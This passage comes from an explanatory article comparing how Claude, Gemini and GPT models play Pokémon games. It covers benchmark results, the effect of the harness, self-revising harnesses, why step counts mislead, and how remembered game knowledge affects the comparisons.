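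The experimenter was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude in the same harness. Gemini's lead on the streams might have been due to one tree blocking the way, which Claude could not tell from ordinary trees. The experimenter had not tested whether Gemini could. These impressions were formed in the early game while the harness was still changing, so they can't establish which model was better.

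The notes also show that a shared harness can't always be identical for every model. Gemini noticed the screenshot consistently only when the harness joined the accompanying text into one block. o3 often overlooked information in tool outputs, so the experimenter had to send it as a separate message. Using Claude's format for all three models would have put Gemini and o3 at a disadvantage.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a set of tests based on 12 video games. Its Pokémon Red test ends at Brock, the first gym leader. The score is the percentage of 12 story events that the player triggers before the run ends. The models received the state of the game as text, and at each step they reviewed their last action, made a plan and acted. Each score is an average over at least three attempts.

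| Player | Score | Story events out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 10.7 |
| Human beginners | 86.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 4.7 |

With text alone, Gemini led Claude by about 19 points, or a little more than two events. Claude's results varied a lot between attempts, while Gemini scored the same every time. When Park and colleagues added screenshots, Claude rose to 72.2 and Gemini stayed at 83.3, which cut the gap to about 11 points.

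This is better evidence than the streams provide that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the stronger player, but it covers only the first of eight badges. The harness clearly mattered too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Brock and two more gym leaders in Hershey's harness, but in Orak it triggered, on average, fewer than eight of the events leading up to Brock.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues designed the PokéAgent Challenge to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. They ran five models in one harness, then tried models in other harnesses. The task was to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader. Their own harness included route-finding code, a knowledge store, and helper agents to handle battles, solve gym puzzles and check whether the player had met its objectives.

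In this harness, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but it took far longer, its times varied widely, and it cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 came between them in both time and cost. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

The harness made at least as much difference. Without one, the models completed effectively none of the task. They wandered around, repeated actions that had failed, and got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues also tested three programming assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, with tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding routes. These assistants struggled to keep track of their progress, although they used the same kinds of models that succeeded in the specialized harness.

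Gemini's lead over Claude in this test is partly due to speed, because the game kept running while the model reasoned. On the Twitch streams the emulator waits, so a model that plays well but thinks slowly would do better there. One of the test's authors works at Google DeepMind, which also helped fund the project, but the harness is public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

### Harnesses that the model writes itself

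In his later runs, Zhang left much of the work of building the harness to Gemini. Starting with Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, he replaced the ready-made pathfinder and puzzle agent with general tools for writing code, creating helper agents and editing a notepad. Gemini beat Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and finished Pokémon Crystal that November.

Building its own tools also gave Gemini new ways to get stuck. In Yellow Legacy, it wrote a tool to select a destination from the menu for Fly, a move that takes the player to towns already visited. It then called the tool in the wrong format and spent 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, in a loop.

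Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, automated the part of the job that Zhang still did by hand. After a set number of steps, a second instance of the model reads the recent record of play and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or a goal that has stalled. It then makes four kinds of changes:

- It rewrites the instructions to address the problems it found.
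- It creates, edits or deletes helper agents.
- It turns successful sequences of actions into reusable skills, and repairs code that has failed.
- It adds missing facts to the memory and updates old ones.

The player continues from the same place with the revised harness, as Gemini did in Zhang's first run. But here the model makes the changes itself, so they count as part of its performance.

The team compared this method with a minimal harness and an expert-built one, using at least three runs per condition. The minimal harness provided screenshots, buttons, a general prompt and a text map of the visible area, but no notes. The expert harness had route-finding code, a damage calculator, a chart of which attacks work against which Pokémon, and a list of objectives. On both Red and Emerald, the self-revised harness closed more than half the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert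 harnesses. It did worse than the expert harness in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. On Emerald, up to the third gym, the typical results were:

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, in the best version |
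| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13%, for a similar cost or more |

Flash's best version began with a harness from an earlier successful run and kept revising it. Flash-Lite did worse with the extra tools than without them, apparently because it could not use them well.

*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on a closely related method, reports that harnesses the model built itself matched or beat the expert one for about the first 80% of the Emerald test. Reusing a finished harness sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but if the model could no longer revise that harness, performance got worse as the game became harder.

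In April 2025, Bradshaw doubted that models could write their own harnesses. These results show that a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro could, though Flash-Lite could not. The game-playing comparison used only Gemini models, so it doesn't show whether Claude would be better or worse at this.

The 98% in the minimal harness also complicates the PokéAgent finding that models make no progress without a harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no notes, helpers or route-finding code, yet it nearly completed a longer section of the same game. It may have needed little more than a readable map of what was on the screen. It is also newer than the models in the earlier test, which may explain some of the difference.

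### Later runs with less help

Karten and colleagues also compared two generations of Gemini in the same harness on Pokémon Crystal. Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The biggest difference came in a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits at first because it thought they were dangerous. When it ran out of safer ideas, it stepped into one and found the way forward, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept cycling through bad assumptions.

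Around March 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue again in a much weaker harness. Zhang had removed the minimap, the ready-made pathfinder and boulder-puzzle agents, and the information about which tiles were walkable. Gemini could still write Python code, including its own pathfinder. People who followed both streams considered this harness roughly comparable to Claude's, and Gemini finished with it before Claude had finished at all.

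Claude's progress was slower. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an 11-floor office building, and then spent more than 50,000 steps inside. It needed a key card on the floor, but it often missed items and had come to treat those on the ground as worthless. It passed the Safari Zone, which Hershey had expected to be a serious obstacle, in about 8,000 steps. Then it spent 112,000 steps in a mansion because it couldn't work out which switches opened which barriers.

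Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps. It then got stuck on the boulder puzzles there for months, apparently because it could not see the floor switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every possible tile.

Some viewers thought this was a failure of reasoning more than of vision. They had watched Opus 4.6 notice that the tile looked different and then dismiss it as an item or floor decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

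Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the switches, solved the puzzles and finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, about a year after Gemini's first win on Blue. It was better than Opus 4.6 at seeing what was on the screen and avoiding other trainers, but people who followed the stream did not consider it a big leap in intelligence. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig. Earlier Claude models kept using that move to escape from caves, which undid their progress.

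In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed, working from screenshots. FireRed is a remake of Red with clearer graphics, so the result does not belong in the same series as the Red runs.

### Was Claude's stream the purer test?

Viewers often treated Claude's stream as the purer measure of a model because Claude got less help. This was partly true in April 2025, since Claude had no minimap or puzzle specialist. By the spring of 2026, Gemini had also finished a game without either, and Claude's harness had changed many times.

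For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots as a visual memory. He also let Claude issue longer sequences of button presses and press A several times in one step to get through menus and dialogue. At other times he had removed the critic, some hints for interpreting the picture, and some general advice in the prompt. But the harness still marked walkable tiles, even in a cave too dark for a human player to see the path.

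The new tools probably did not decide the outcome. Opus 4.7 could see the Victory Road switches without zooming in, and it rarely used the zoom tool in the critical parts. The saved screenshots helped occasionally, such as when it was trying to recognize a Pokémon Center. One viewer thought the faster menu presses mattered more, because they let Claude escape random battles without those battles filling its memory.

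Opus 4.7 won with a new harness, so its win doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. When viewers asked whether Opus 4.6 would also have won with the new harness, people who tracked the stream did not know. Gemini's win in 2025 had the same problem on a larger scale. Claude's stream is good evidence that the models improved over 15 months, but not of how much each version contributed.

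### Why step counts mislead

Longer button sequences also make Claude's step counts hard to compare. Suppose a player must walk 12 tiles down a corridor and then press A eight times to get through a conversation. With one press per step, this takes 20 steps. If the harness allows five presses per step, the same play takes five steps, three for the walk and two for the conversation.

The step count can fall even when the play gets worse. A model that wasted ten presses would need 30 in all, but at five per step that is only six steps. Some viewers suspected that something like this had happened, with Opus 4.7 using more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Longer sequences might not have helped an older model, though, because a model that acts without checking the screen can make more mistakes before it notices.

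Results are even harder to compare between projects. Karten and colleagues note that GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, while Gemini's first run on Blue took about 106,500 actions. The projects had no shared definition of a step, action or turn, so GPT-5 was not necessarily 16 times as efficient.

*Continual Harness* counts individual button presses, which solves this problem. But a press count leaves out how long a model thought and what that cost, and ranking by hours favors models that respond quickly. In the PokéAgent competition, a team called Deepest used the fewest steps of any finisher, 649, but came fifth by time. The winning team took 1,608 steps and finished in about a third of Deepest's time. The winners had used a language model to write scripts for each part of the game, then trained small neural networks to imitate and improve on them.

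### Remembered game knowledge

All these models were trained on text about Pokémon. Claude and Gemini both referred to details from this training, such as the order of the main events and the rough location of important items. Finishing the game therefore does not prove that a model worked out what to do on its own.

This may also have affected the original race. One explanation for Gemini's lead is that it had already learned, as later Claude models had, that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that the player must cut down. The *Research Notes* experimenter had guessed that Gemini could see the tree better than Claude, but Gemini might not have needed better vision if it had learned where the tree was.

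But models do not always use what they know about the game. In the tests for *Research Notes*, all three models knew that the player meets Professor Oak in the grass north of the first town, yet they often mistook his assistant for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to make the story advance. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co. looking for a key card whose location is given in walkthroughs. Remembered knowledge seems to help more with the general plan than with individual mazes and puzzles.

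Playing from screenshots, as Fable 5 did, does not remove this advantage. FireRed has largely the same story and map as Red, and there are just as many guides to it. A better test would use a game the model could not have read about.

Gemini once faced a similar situation by accident. On Cycling Road, a slope keeps pushing the player south, and Gemini landed on a tile where the only way out was north. A human could escape by pressing the buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses. Gemini spent four hours trying to walk out, use an escape item and dig before it used Fly to leave for another town. As Google pointed out in *Gemini 2.5*, no guide could have described this trap, because it existed only in Zhang's harness.
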